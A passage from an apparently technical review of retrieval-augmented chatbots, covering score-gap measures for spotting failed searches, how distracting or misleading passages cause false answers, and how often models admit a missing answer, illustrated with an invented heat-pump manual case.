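| Best score | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Score gap | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| σ | 0.007 | 0.067 |
| NQC: σ / mean score | 0.009 | 0.093 |
| LSMV: best score × σ | 0.006 | 0.057 |

A cut-off on the best score would either accept both of these questions or refuse both. A rule that requires a score gap of at least 0.10 refuses the first and accepts the second. The rule works if a right passage stands out from the rest of the list, while a failed search returns many passages that are about equally close.

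The next table gives AUROC for the best score and then for the score gap, with k = 25.

| Method | BEIR (topic) | TEMPO (time) | BRIGHT (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.701 → 0.695 | 0.472 → 0.526 | 0.611 → 0.622 |
| BGE | 0.749 → 0.805 | 0.626 → 0.701 | 0.538 → 0.608 |
| Instructor-Large | 0.583 → 0.724 | 0.563 → 0.664 | 0.534 → 0.619 |
| Qwen | 0.698 → 0.787 | 0.536 → 0.661 | 0.571 → 0.653 |
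| ReasonIR | 0.621 → 0.626 | 0.544 → 0.638 | 0.520 → 0.611 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.689 → 0.748 | 0.584 → 0.662 | 0.552 → 0.622 |

The score gap identified failed searches better than the best score did for every embedding model in every group, with negligible extra computation. But the gains are moderate. With an AUROC of 0.622, a cut-off that accepts 90% of the successful searches still accepts at least 66% of the failed ones.

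Holdcroft and colleagues conclude that switching from the best score to a measure of spread matters much more than which measure is chosen. This fits their results for embedding models on TEMPO and BRIGHT, where every spread measure beat the best score. On BEIR, the choice of measure mattered more. NQC did worse than the best score for SBERT (0.713 against 0.718) and ReasonIR (0.583 against 0.621), while LSMV beat the best score for both models.

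Results also varied greatly between datasets. Averaged over the methods, the score gap did better than the best score on 23 of the 28. It raised AUROC from 0.523 to 0.770 on one set of mathematical questions, and from 0.404 to 0.511 on TEMPO's law questions. On the law questions, failed searches tended to have higher best scores than successful ones, so the best score was misleading, and the score gap was no better than guessing. A law firm could easily find that neither measure helps it detect failed searches.

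BGE's gain also depends on the number of passages retrieved. With k = 5, a common setting for chatbots, the gain almost disappeared on BEIR (0.749 to 0.755) and TEMPO (0.626 to 0.629), though it was still 0.045 on BRIGHT. The stricter definition of success, which then required a relevant passage among the first five, may partly explain this. To avoid relying on only five scores, a chatbot can fetch 25 and still pass only five passages to the language model.

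### Does the score gap lead to better answers?

Finding a relevant passage does not guarantee a right answer, so Holdcroft and colleagues also tested answers on 1,384 BRIGHT questions. For each question, they gave the first five retrieved documents to the language model Qwen3.6-27B and told it not to refuse. A second model, GPT-4o, judged each answer against the benchmark's reference documents. They ranked the questions by confidence and calculated accuracy as if the chatbot had answered only the top 10%, 25% or 50%.

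| Confidence measure | 10% answered | 25% answered | 50% answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 65.8% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Score gap (k = 25) | 74.1% | 71.0% | 68.8% |

Without any filtering, 63.5% of the answers were correct. The best score therefore added only 2.3 points even when the chatbot refused nine questions out of ten. The score gap added 10.6 points at that setting, but a chatbot that answers one question in ten is of little use. At the more realistic setting of 50%, it added 5.3 points. (The paper describes these figures as averages over 11 search methods, but its detailed results list 14.)

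Neither measure predicted correct answers as well as it predicted successful searches. For correct answers, the average AUROC was 0.513 for the best score and 0.573 for the score gap, or 0.555 if the gap used only the first five scores. This is probably because the model sometimes answers correctly from its own knowledge after a failed search and sometimes misreads a good passage. Search scores alone cannot reveal either case.

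The averages hide a few reversals. With the embedding model Qwen2, accuracy was only 39.1% on the 10% of questions with the highest best scores, compared with 65.8% on all questions and 76.8% on those selected by the score gap. With RaDeR, an embedding model trained for reasoning, selecting the same share of questions by best score gave higher accuracy than selecting by score gap (72.5% versus 66.7%). Holdcroft and colleagues used one answering model, one judging model and public benchmarks, so an operator would have to repeat the comparison on real questions before switching measures.

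The score gap also can't filter out single passages, because it describes the search as a whole. The chatbot answers using all five passages when the gap is large, including any wrong ones, and may refuse to answer when the gap is small, even if one of the five contains the answer.

### Earlier work on predicting search quality

Judging a search without knowing the right documents is an old problem in information retrieval, where it is called query performance prediction. Some predictors use only features of the query, such as its length or how rare its words are. Others, including NQC (2009), use the search results. Researchers developed many of these predictors for keyword search and hoped to use them to choose a better search method for difficult queries.

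*Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (Chifu, Déjean et al., 2025) tested such predictors on four collections and found that their accuracy depended far more on the collection than on the search method. With BM25, NQC's correlation with search quality was 0.354 on a collection of news and government texts, but −0.010 on MS MARCO web searches. Combining several predictors helped only slightly.

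The practical gains were tiny. In one test, Chifu and colleagues trained programs to decide whether to expand each query with related words. Expanding every query gave a ranking score of 0.5322 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the best program reached 0.5325, and perfect choices would have reached only 0.5393. Choosing between BM25 and SPLADE left more room for improvement. BM25 alone scored 0.5106 and perfect choices would have scored 0.5476, but the best program reached only 0.5121.

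These results do not rule out using a predictor to decide when to refuse. Refusing only requires detecting that one search has probably failed, whereas choosing between two search methods requires predicting which will do better, and both may fail on the same queries. However, the weak correlations suggest that a measure that works on one collection may fail on another.

Other evidence favours the best score. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) argues that it is probably an effective predictor for neural search methods, since their scores reflect relevance more accurately. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, using the embedding model E5 and an answering model with 8 billion parameters. The best score had a rank correlation of 0.234 with answer quality,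 compared with 0.121 for NQC. Both correlations are weak, but their order is the reverse of what the work of Holdcroft and colleagues suggests. Natural Questions is closer to topic matching than to reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

For questions that need several passages, Bacellar (2026), in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, counted a search as successful only if every needed passage was among the first five. In all five combinations of dataset and search system, the difference between the best and second-best scores predicted success less well than the best score did. This makes sense because when a search finds two needed passages, both may score high, with almost no difference between them. It does not contradict the results for the score gap with k = 25, which compares the best passage with one much further down the list.

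No single measure was best in all five of Bacellar's tests. On one dataset, question length alone did as well as anything else, because longer questions tended to need more steps. A logistic model that combined up to nine measures was the best or nearly the best in every test. In one test, answering only the half of the questions with the highest confidence cut the share of failed searches from 39.5% to 20.6%. But when Bacellar tuned the cut-off to meet a target failure rate, the cut-off missed that target on new questions in 56% to 67% of random data splits.

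### Tests on specialised collections

Two studies come closer to the setting of a company chatbot. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a prototype assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Its search runs on a phone and covers 63,650 passages from 87 clinical guidelines. Ren wanted the assistant to ignore retrieved text that was unlikely to help. Cosine similarity separated relevant from irrelevant passages with an AUROC of 0.72. A measure of spread, the best passage's margin over the other retrieved passages, did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.57.

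Ren then looked at particular cut-offs for passages with a complete, specific answer, which made up about 20% of those judged.

| Cosine cut-off | Passages kept | Kept passages that are good | Good passages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 26% | 90% |
| 0.55 | 36% | 35% | 63% |
| 0.60 | 11% | 41% | 24% |

The strictest cut-off discards three-quarters of the good passages, and most of the passages it keeps are still not good enough. In a smaller test with 300 questions and an earlier answering model, similarity also failed to predict whether the retrieved text would improve the answer (AUROC 0.50, no better than chance). Using the text only when it helped would have raised the share of key facts in the answers from 0.297 to 0.354. Ren concludes that a usable signal would have to come from the answering model.

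*Your Retriever Already Knows* (Veselý, Průšek and Franc, 2026) found that a trained combination of measures predicted whether a search had succeeded far better than the best score alone. The paper used 14,514 questions about page images from eight fields, including energy, finance and pharmaceuticals, and counted a search as successful if it found a page that fully answered the question. The best score had an average AUROC of 0.593, while a predictor with 24 inputs reached 0.856 and took 2 milliseconds per question. Fifteen inputs describe the shape of the score list, four describe the overall level of the scores, and five describe the question's wording, such as its length.

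This predictor needs labelled examples. Veselý and colleagues trained a separate version for each field on 1,032 to 1,747 questions. When they tested the predictor on a field outside its training data, the average AUROC fell to 0.706. A company might therefore gain a lot from this method if it has a thousand labelled questions, but it should expect much less if it uses a predictor trained on other documents.

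The second test used documents from the Czech nuclear regulator and included questions with no answer in the collection. The best score separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.489, no better than guessing. The trained predictor reached 0.934, apparently because the scores for unanswerable questions varied little from one result to the next. But GPT-4o wrote all the questions, and the predictor may have picked up differences in wording between the answerable and unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions were also about topics entirely absent from the documents, so the test did not include unanswerable questions on topics the documents cover.

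Near-identical manuals could make the score gap too small when the answer is in the collection and too large when it is missing. Suppose the company adds the HP-250 data sheet to a collection that already covers 30 similar products. The sheet may rank first, but the next 24 passages score almost as high, so the gap is small and the chatbot refuses a question it could answer. If the HP-250 sheet is missing and the HP-200 is the only similar product, the HP-200 passage may score much higher than the rest, so the gap is large and the chatbot answers with the wrong limit.

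## How wrong passages lead to false answers

If the retrieved passages lack the answer but the language model answers anyway, it usually produces the false detail by copying something of the right kind from a passage or by guessing from what it learned in training. For example, it may copy a date for a "when" question or a pressure for a question about limits.

The way the program builds the prompt explains why the model copies from wrong passages. The program supplies the passages as the material to answer from. It normally omits their distances from the question, and it doesn't include a warning that they were only the nearest ones available. The HP-200 passage therefore reaches the model in the same form as an HP-250 data sheet would.

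*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model copied the wrong date even though the right one was also in the prompt. The question was when the series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. One passage gave the correct date, April 2005. Another gave September 29, 2007, when the channel began showing a later version dubbed by a different company. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, answered with the later date, which matched the series and channel in the question but was not when the series first aired there.

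### Random, distracting and misleading passages

The risk of a false answer depends on the kind of passage the search returns. The table gives invented examples for the question "What is the pressure limit of the HP-250?"

| Kind | Example | Relation to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Staff may carry over five days of holiday | Unrelated |
| Distracting | The HP-200 has a pressure limit of 3 bar | Resembles the question but lacks its answer |
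| Misleading | The pressure limit is 3 bar (from the HP-200 manual, with no model name) | Appears to answer the question but supports a wrong answer |

The distinction between random and distracting passages comes from *The Power of Noise* (2024), which added both kinds to prompts that already contained the right passage. A single distracting passage cut accuracy by up to 25%, while random passages sometimes raised it.

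Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *The Powerless Noise* and confirmed that distracting passages lower accuracy. With Llama-2-7B, one such passage lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 42.8%, and eight lowered it to 37.4%.

The benefit of random passages depended on an unusual prompt and a short answer limit. The original experiments cut answers off after 15 tokens and told the model to write a special code if it found no answer. Models that received only the right passage often ran out of tokens or wrote the code, and adding random text reduced these failures. Mazuryk and colleagues removed the instruction to write the code and allowed 100 tokens. Llama 3 then scored 87.0% with the right passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages added. Three other newer models lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points.

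Random text is thus mostly harmless, at least in these amounts. This limits what a distance cut-off can achieve, because it most reliably removes unrelated passages, which do the least damage.

### The distracting effect

Some passages that lack the answer are much more tempting than others. Amiraz and colleagues measure this for a question q, a passage p and a particular language model:

distracting effect = 1 − P(model abstains | q, p)

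They calculate it as follows:

1. They choose a passage that doesn't contain the answer. A program checks that the correct answer does not appear in the passage, and a second model checks that the passage does not imply it.
2. They give the language model the question and this one passage, with instructions to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer and not to use its own knowledge.
3. They read off the probability that the model assigns to the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", and subtract it from 1.

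If the model abstains with a probability of 0.9, the distracting effect is 0.1. The calculation takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate an answer. But the measure doesn't show what the model would answer. It also gives high values for nearly every passage if the model tends not to follow the instruction to abstain, as was the case with Falcon-3-3B. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it to compare passages for the same question. The most distracting passages were largely the same across the seven models they tested, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters.

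Some of the passages came from searching Wikipedia for answers to 4,700 questions from four public datasets and keeping the results that lacked the answer. A language model wrote the others, which were four kinds of distracting text. The examples here are again invented.

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Related topic | The HP-200 has a pressure limit of 3 bar |
| Hypothetical | With a reinforced tank, the HP-250 would have a limit of 4 bar |
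| Negation | It is a common mistake to think that the HP-250 has a limit of 3 bar |
| Modal statement (uncertain) | The HP-250 may have a limit of 3 bar |

Among the written texts, uncertain statements were the most distracting on average, and texts on related topics were the least. The HP-200 page could still be distracting, because the most distracting passages overall tended to come from ordinary search followed by a reranker, and a real search selects passages for their closeness to the question.

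Amiraz and colleagues then placed a distracting passage beside the right one, in both orders, and averaged the results. They called a passage "weak" if its distracting effect was below 0.2 and "hard" if it was above 0.8. For four of the seven models, the table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions with only the right passage, and how many percentage points it fell when a distracting passage was added.

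| Model | Correct with right passage only | Points lost to a weak passage | Points lost to a hard passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |

A single hard passage lowered the seven models' scores by 6 to 11 percentage points. The largest model's score fell the least, by 6 points.

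### Why better search returns more tempting errors

Wrong passages near the top of the search results had a larger distracting effect than those further down, for every search method and model tested. Adding a reranker raised the average distracting effect of the wrong passages in the top five.

Wrong passages probably mislead the language model because the features that make them rank high also make them look like answers. They share the question's subject, vocabulary and kind of fact. A reranker can discard passages that share only a few words with the question, so the wrong passages that remain are the ones that most resemble an answer.

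This measurement is not a reason to avoid rerankers, because it covers only the wrong passages. A reranker may also bring the right passage into the prompt more often. But a firm that improves its search should expect the remaining errors to be more convincing.

One possible response is to train the language model on such passages. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions, half of them paired with five strongly distracting passages and none that contained the answer. On new questions whose passages all lacked the answer, the model's accuracy rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. Training on ordinary search results raised it only to about 20%.

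That gain is of little use to the heat-pump maker. If no passage contains the answer, the model can only answer correctly from memory, and it has not memorized the HP-250's pressure limit. The training also rewarded the model for answering without a supporting passage, when the company would want it to decline.

### How newer models cope

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. More recent tests confirm the basic effect but show large differences between models. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) changed one document in a set that had been enough to answer the question, and accuracy consistently fell.

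*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) also used an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, but varied the amount of distracting text. In prompts of 128,000 tokens, accuracy on Natural Questions was 87.0% when all the filler was easy to ignore. It fell to 72.5% when a tenth of the filler was strongly distracting, and to 62.5% when four-fifths was. More than half of the loss came from the first tenth. In prompts of 4,000 tokens, which is closer to a typical chatbot prompt, accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 84.0% when four-fifths of the filler was strongly distracting.

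*VELD-QA* (2026) tested current models on questions about long documents. It compared their answers when given only the pages with the evidence to their answers when given the three pages returned by a search. When those three pages included all the evidence, the extra pages lowered the scores of GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models by 1.9 to 4.2 points. When the search missed a page with evidence, their scores fell by 35 to 39 points.

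Two slightly older models did far worse. Even with all the evidence in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. In the heat-pump example, the equivalent error would be citing the HP-250 data sheet but copying a number from the wrong row.

A firm that uses one of the strongest models can therefore probably worry less about the search returning an extra page along with the right one. But *VELD-QA* used whatever extra pages the search returned, without selecting especially distracting ones, so near-identical manuals would be a harder test.

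### When the HP-200 passage names its model

The sentence "The HP-200 has a pressure limit of 3 bar" is true and names the product, so a careful reader can reject it as an answer about the HP-250. Without its heading, the passage may read only "The pressure limit is 3 bar", and the model cannot tell from the text that the number belongs to another product. The same table row can therefore be distracting or misleading, depending on where the passage begins.

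Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, come close to testing this difference. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option for "insufficient information", and three short passages for each question. One of their questions, for example, could ask for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. The passages would then be:

- the right passage, which gives the wage for that date
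- a true passage about something else, such as the wage on January 1, 2016
- a false passage, which gives the 2016 wage as the wage for 2015.

The last two support the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and counted only questions that a model answered correctly without any passage. The table shows how often the models then switched to the wrong answer.

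| Passages in the prompt | True, about something else | False |
|---|---|---|
| Only this passage | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Right passage first, then this one | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| This passage first, then the right one | 1.4% | 38.1% |

An HP-200 passage that names its model corresponds to the middle column. One without the name is closer to the last column, although it contains no explicit false statement about the HP-250. The results suggest that keeping the product name with each passage would prevent many errors, and that adding the HP-250 data sheet would prevent most of the rest.

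But even a clearly labelled passage can do harm on its own. The average of 29.3% includes one model, OLMo-2-13B, that switched in 72.8% of cases; the other five averaged 20.6%. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of mismatch, and was 7.6% for one set of questions about places but 73.6% for questions about different people or things that share a name. Those two sets came from different sources, so the kind of mismatch may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, the high rate for shared names is a concern for a company whose products have nearly the same name.

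These rates may also be higher for company documents. The models could already answer these questions correctly, but still gave wrong answers when shown wrong passages. They have not learned the HP-250's limit, so they have no correct answer to give instead of one from a wrong passage.

Models give wrong answers partly because they don't notice that a passage is irrelevant to the question. When Wang and colleagues asked models directly whether a true but irrelevant passage applied to the question, the models recognised that it didn't in only 62.4% of cases. Even among passages that a model had correctly rejected in this separate test, it still chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time.

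Instructing the model to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to abstain, reduced wrong answers from 29.3% to 15.1% when the prompt contained only a true passage about something else. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the prompt contained only the right passage.

### Order and contradictions

The last column of the table shows that order has a large effect, and programs often list passages by rank. If an unlabelled HP-200 passage ranks first and the HP-250 data sheet second, the wrong number has the better position.

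However, models may rely more on text close to the question than on text that comes first. Wang and colleagues put the question before the passages, so the first passage was also the closest to the question. Mazuryk and colleagues put the question at the end, and Llama-2-7B did best when the right passage came last. With 18 distracting passages, its accuracy was 37.9% when the right passage came last, 23.6% when it came first and 18.0% when it was in the middle. Both results would fit this explanation, but the two studies used different models and passages.

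Two passages can also openly contradict each other, as an old manual and a later service bulletin may. Ideally, the chatbot would mention the conflict. *ConflictScore* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B on 100 questions with conflicting web pages and found that the models often presented only one side. Asking for a balanced report barely helped. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the main measure of one-sidedness fell from 0.513 to 0.504.

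### Missing and misleading evidence

Many chatbots are instructed to abstain if the passages lack the answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested whether this instruction also protects against misleading passages. In the test, GRAB-RAG, a model gets the same questions under four conditions, each with five passages.

| Condition | Passages | Correct behaviour |
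|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Five places filled with right passages, repeated as needed | Answer |
| Degraded | Three places filled with right passages, two with wrong ones | Answer |
| Missing | Five high-ranking passages without the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | Four such passages and one altered to support a wrong answer | Abstain |

A program created misleading passages by replacing the correct answer in an accurate passage with a wrong answer of the same type. For example, it changed the year of Mount Etna's last eruption from 2017 to 1997. This worked for 532 of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several facts. Setiawan judged 13% of a sample of 200 altered passages to be obviously broken, but leaving these out did not change the overall result.

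Setiawan tested three small models: Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt told them to abstain if the passages lacked enough information. They answered at most 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing. When they were given a misleading passage, they answered 41.6% of the questions on average. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error, about a third were wrong in some other way, and only 3% were correct.

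Results varied widely around this average. When given a misleading passage, Llama answered 74.3% of the Natural Questions, while Phi answered only 13.6% of the HotpotQA questions. Setiawan suggests that an altered fact in HotpotQA often conflicts with the other facts needed for the answer, which makes it easier to notice. Phi also refused more questions in general, including many that it should have answered.

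The models did well when the evidence was missing, even though the wrong passages there were also high-ranking search results. The response format may have helped, because the models had to record a decision to answer or abstain before writing anything else. Setiawan also used passages as the search ranked them, whereas Amiraz and colleagues chose the most distracting ones for their tests of accuracy.

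Misleading passages lead to false answers partly because of a flaw in the instruction. The model is told to check whether the passages contain enough information, and an altered passage appears to contain it. A person who knew only those five passages would also answer 1997. A pressure table without a product name would mislead a person in the same way, so it makes more sense to fix the passage than to blame the model.

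### Checking the answer against the model's memory

Asking the models to first reason about the evidence only slightly reduced the share of misleading questions they answered, from 41.6% to 37.8%. Setiawan also tried two checks in which the model answers the question twice, once with the passages and once from memory.

The first check compares the model's answer from memory with its answer based on the passages. If they differ and the model is confident of its answer from memory, the system abstains. The second check uses another model to test whether any retrieved passage contradicts the answer from memory, and the system abstains if one does. If the model has no confident answer from memory, both checks accept the answer based on the passages.

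| Method | Misleading: answered | Supportive: answered | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | – |
| Instruction to reason first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compare the two answers | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Test passages for contradiction | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column shows the share of questions that the other methods refused, among those that had supportive passages and that a model answered correctly under the plain instruction to abstain. Comparing the two answers prevented most of the false answers but also discarded half of the correct ones.

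The main weakness is the model's memory. From memory alone, the models answered only 12% of the 532 questions correctly. When Setiawan replaced Llama's remembered answer with the true one in the contradiction test on Natural Questions, the share of correct answers lost fell from 30.5% to 1.1%. No working system could do this, because it would need to know the answer already.

These checks work especially poorly for company facts. If the model answers that it doesn't know the HP-250's limit, the checks let the misleading passage through. Phi, for example, declined to answer 95% of HotpotQA questions from memory, and comparing answers reduced false acceptances only from 13.6% to 13.0%. If the model instead states a made-up limit, the checks may reject the correct data sheet. Setiawan presents the checks as diagnostic tools and does not recommend them for use.

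The study did not test larger models. Results from *VELD-QA* suggest that the strongest current models are better at ignoring extra pages, but that is a different skill from noticing that a fluent, relevant passage is false.

### Errors with the right passage in the prompt

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave small models a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. With the passage, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed to answer without one. It also got wrong 41.6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

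Most of the 7B model's wrong answers had little to do with the passage, and 24% were refusals even though the passage contained the answer. When asked who directed *Schindler's List*, a smaller model from the same family took the wrong name from the passage and answered with the actor Liam Neeson.

The figure of 14.6% almost certainly exaggerates the problem. Pandey counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so "between 1887 and 1889" was marked wrong when the reference was "1889". Counting such answers would raise the figure to about 21%. Pandey also found the passages by searching for the answer's wording, so some may mention it only in passing. Mazuryk and colleagues gave the same model the passages that the Natural Questions dataset marks as containing the answer, accepted any reply that included that answer, and measured 87.1% accuracy. Their test also included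 questions that the model could answer from memory, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes of such errors inside the model. It uses attribution graphs, which map how strongly each token affects the others as text passes through a language model's layers. For each of three datasets, it compares 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama-3 8B.

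Information from the passages tended to pass through more intermediate steps on the way to a correct answer than to a wrong one. Correct answers also tended to draw on many tokens, while wrong answers depended heavily on a few. The retrieved passages did not always contain the evidence, so some of the difference may reflect worse passages or harder questions rather than how the model read the passages.

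Guo and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 667 questions whose prompts all contained both supporting and unhelpful passages. Llama's early layers did more to connect the question's words with each other when it answered correctly, and linked the question sooner to matching text in the passages when it answered wrongly. In the heat-pump example, linking sooner would mean connecting "pressure limit" with "3 bar" before the model had properly processed "HP-250".

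To test this explanation, the researchers changed the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. In the early layers, they strengthened the connections within the question by 50% and halved the weight of the passages. In later layers, they strengthened the question's influence on the emerging answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6% without any retraining. The gain supports the idea that weak attention to the question causes some of the errors, but more than a third of the answers were still wrong. A firm can make this change only if it runs the model itself, since commercial services generally don't give customers access to a model's attention.

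## How often models admit that the answer is missing

If the manuals don't give the HP-250's pressure limit, the chatbot should tell the technician so. Unless the operator adds a separate check, this depends on the language model detecting that the passages lack the answer. Models differ widely in how often they do, and the same model can behave differently with another prompt or search.

### What counts as enough text

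To measure how often models admit that the answer is missing, researchers need a rule for when a model should answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) bases its rule on whether a question has sufficient context, meaning that the retrieved text contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer.

In one of their examples, the question is what year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According to the text, the publisher was the British Railways Board, which operated from 1963 to 2001. The context is sufficient because the answer, 2001, follows from combining these facts, even though no single sentence gives it.

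In another example, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the text is "Ali lives in Paris". This is insufficient because Ali might live in Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

The definition does not require the answer to be true, because a chatbot in use has no reference answer to check it against. A passage that wrongly gives the HP-250's limit as 3 bar therefore counts as sufficient context, while a true statement about the HP-200 does not. A table row that gives a limit without naming a product is more like the sentence about Ali.

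### What models did in 2024

Joren and colleagues tested leading models of the time on 115 deliberately difficult questions, each with retrieved text. People judged the text sufficient to answer 63 of the questions and insufficient for the other 52. The table shows four of the models' results as percentages of each group.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
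|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

On three larger public datasets, a language model judged whether the context was sufficient. When it was not, the models being tested often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, but the strongest models were still right 35–62% of the time. Joren and colleagues think most of these correct answers came from the models' training. Some questions also had only two possible answers, so a guess could be right, and sometimes the context supplied one fact and the model's training supplied the other. Refusing every question with insufficient context would lose all these correct answers, so the researchers combined a sufficiency classifier with a second signal to decide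 whether the model should answer.

Correct answers of this kind were rarer on the 52 difficult questions, where the strongest models were right only 10–23% of the time.

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less often once they received retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. They suspect that any text at all makes a model more confident. But these rates include questions that the text did answer, on which a model should abstain less. Testing whether retrieval helps a model detect a missing answer requires a separate abstention rate for unanswerable questions.

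### A wiki frozen at a date

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, counted them separately for 27 models. The models could search only a 31 March 2025 copy of the wiki for the video game *Minecraft*, with 2,642 pages divided into 11,612 passages. Pages created after that date supplied facts that the search could not find.

A program produced the questions as follows:

1. A language model reads three random passages from the old wiki and writes a short scenario about a player, such as one riding a horse across the plains.
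2. The program looks for passages close to the scenario and picks one of the top five. It uses the old pages for an answerable question and the new pages for an unanswerable one.
3. The language model picks a fact from that passage and adds a question about it to the scenario. For an unanswerable question, the fact must be absent from the most similar old passages.
4. A second model checks that the old wiki answers the answerable questions and does not answer the others.

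Thakur and colleagues also read all the unanswerable questions and replaced 21 malformed ones. The final set has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions.

The scenarios make the test harder in a realistic way, because they make the search more likely to return familiar pages. When Thakur and colleagues removed them, the share of unanswerable questions on which ten models admitted that the answer was missing rose from 50.9% to 57.4%.

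A model might still know a new fact from training, so the unanswerable questions were asked without retrieval. The best score was 19.8%, by GPT-OSS 120B. Its training knowledge ends before any of the new pages existed, so it must have been guessing from older rules of the game.

### One search helps, more searches help less

Under the prompt, the models could use both the passages and their own knowledge, but had to refuse if neither contained the answer. Thirteen models ran both with and without reasoning (working through a problem in text before answering), which brought the total to 40 configurations. The table gives averages over all 40.

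| | No retrieval | One search | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **300 unanswerable questions** | | | |
| Admitted the gap | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denied that the thing exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answered anyway | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| **700 answerable questions** | | | |
| Attempted an answer | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answer accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search that returned five passages made models more accurate and more likely to indicate when an answer was missing. They did so significantly more often in 38 of the 40 configurations. These results are good evidence that retrieval reduces false answers overall. But on average, models still invented answers to about three in ten unanswerable questions.

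In the repeated version, the model first judged whether the five passages were enough and could ask for up to two more rounds of search. In 30 configurations, this significantly reduced how often the model admitted that the answer was missing. It hardly improved accuracy.

Extra searching can lead to a wrong answer. One question asked about the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off date. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained. After further searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube, claimed that this was another name for the Sulfur Cube, and described the wrong creature. A chatbot that kept searching for the HP-250 could likewise end up treating the HP-200 page as the right one.

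Longer prompts may be part of the reason models admit less often that the answer is missing when search is repeated. For 11 models, Thakur and colleagues also tried a single search that returned ten passages. On average, the models admitted that the answer was missing 56.8% of the time with five passages, 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with repeated search. Repeated search also changes the queries and adds a self-assessment step, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of prompt length.

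### Abstention, denial and invention

One question asks how many armor points a horse gets from copper horse armor. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on this item until July 2025. The old pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, each with its own value. Three models responded in three ways:

| Kind of response | Model | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Gemma 4 31B | The context lacks the answer and lists only the other four materials |
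| Denial | Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | The item is not part of the game, so it gives 0 points; golden armor gives 7 |
| Invention | Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval | 8 points |

Llama abstained once it had the passages.

A model has no basis for saying that an item doesn't exist just because it is missing from an old collection, even though denial looks cautious. A technician standing in front of an HP-250 will at least notice the mistake if the chatbot replies that there is no such model. Thakur and colleagues worry more about automated programs that accept the reply without checking it.

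The ranking of models depends on whether denials count as correct. With one search, Command A admitted that the answer was missing on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions, and the Qwen3.5 models did so on only 35.1%. Counting denials as correct too raises these figures to 72.0% and 73.9%. Under both counts, a single search helps and repeated search hurts.

The prompt did not warn the models that the game might contain items newer than their knowledge. An operator could easily add such a warning, but Thakur and colleagues did not test whether it reduces denials.

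### Six ways of searching

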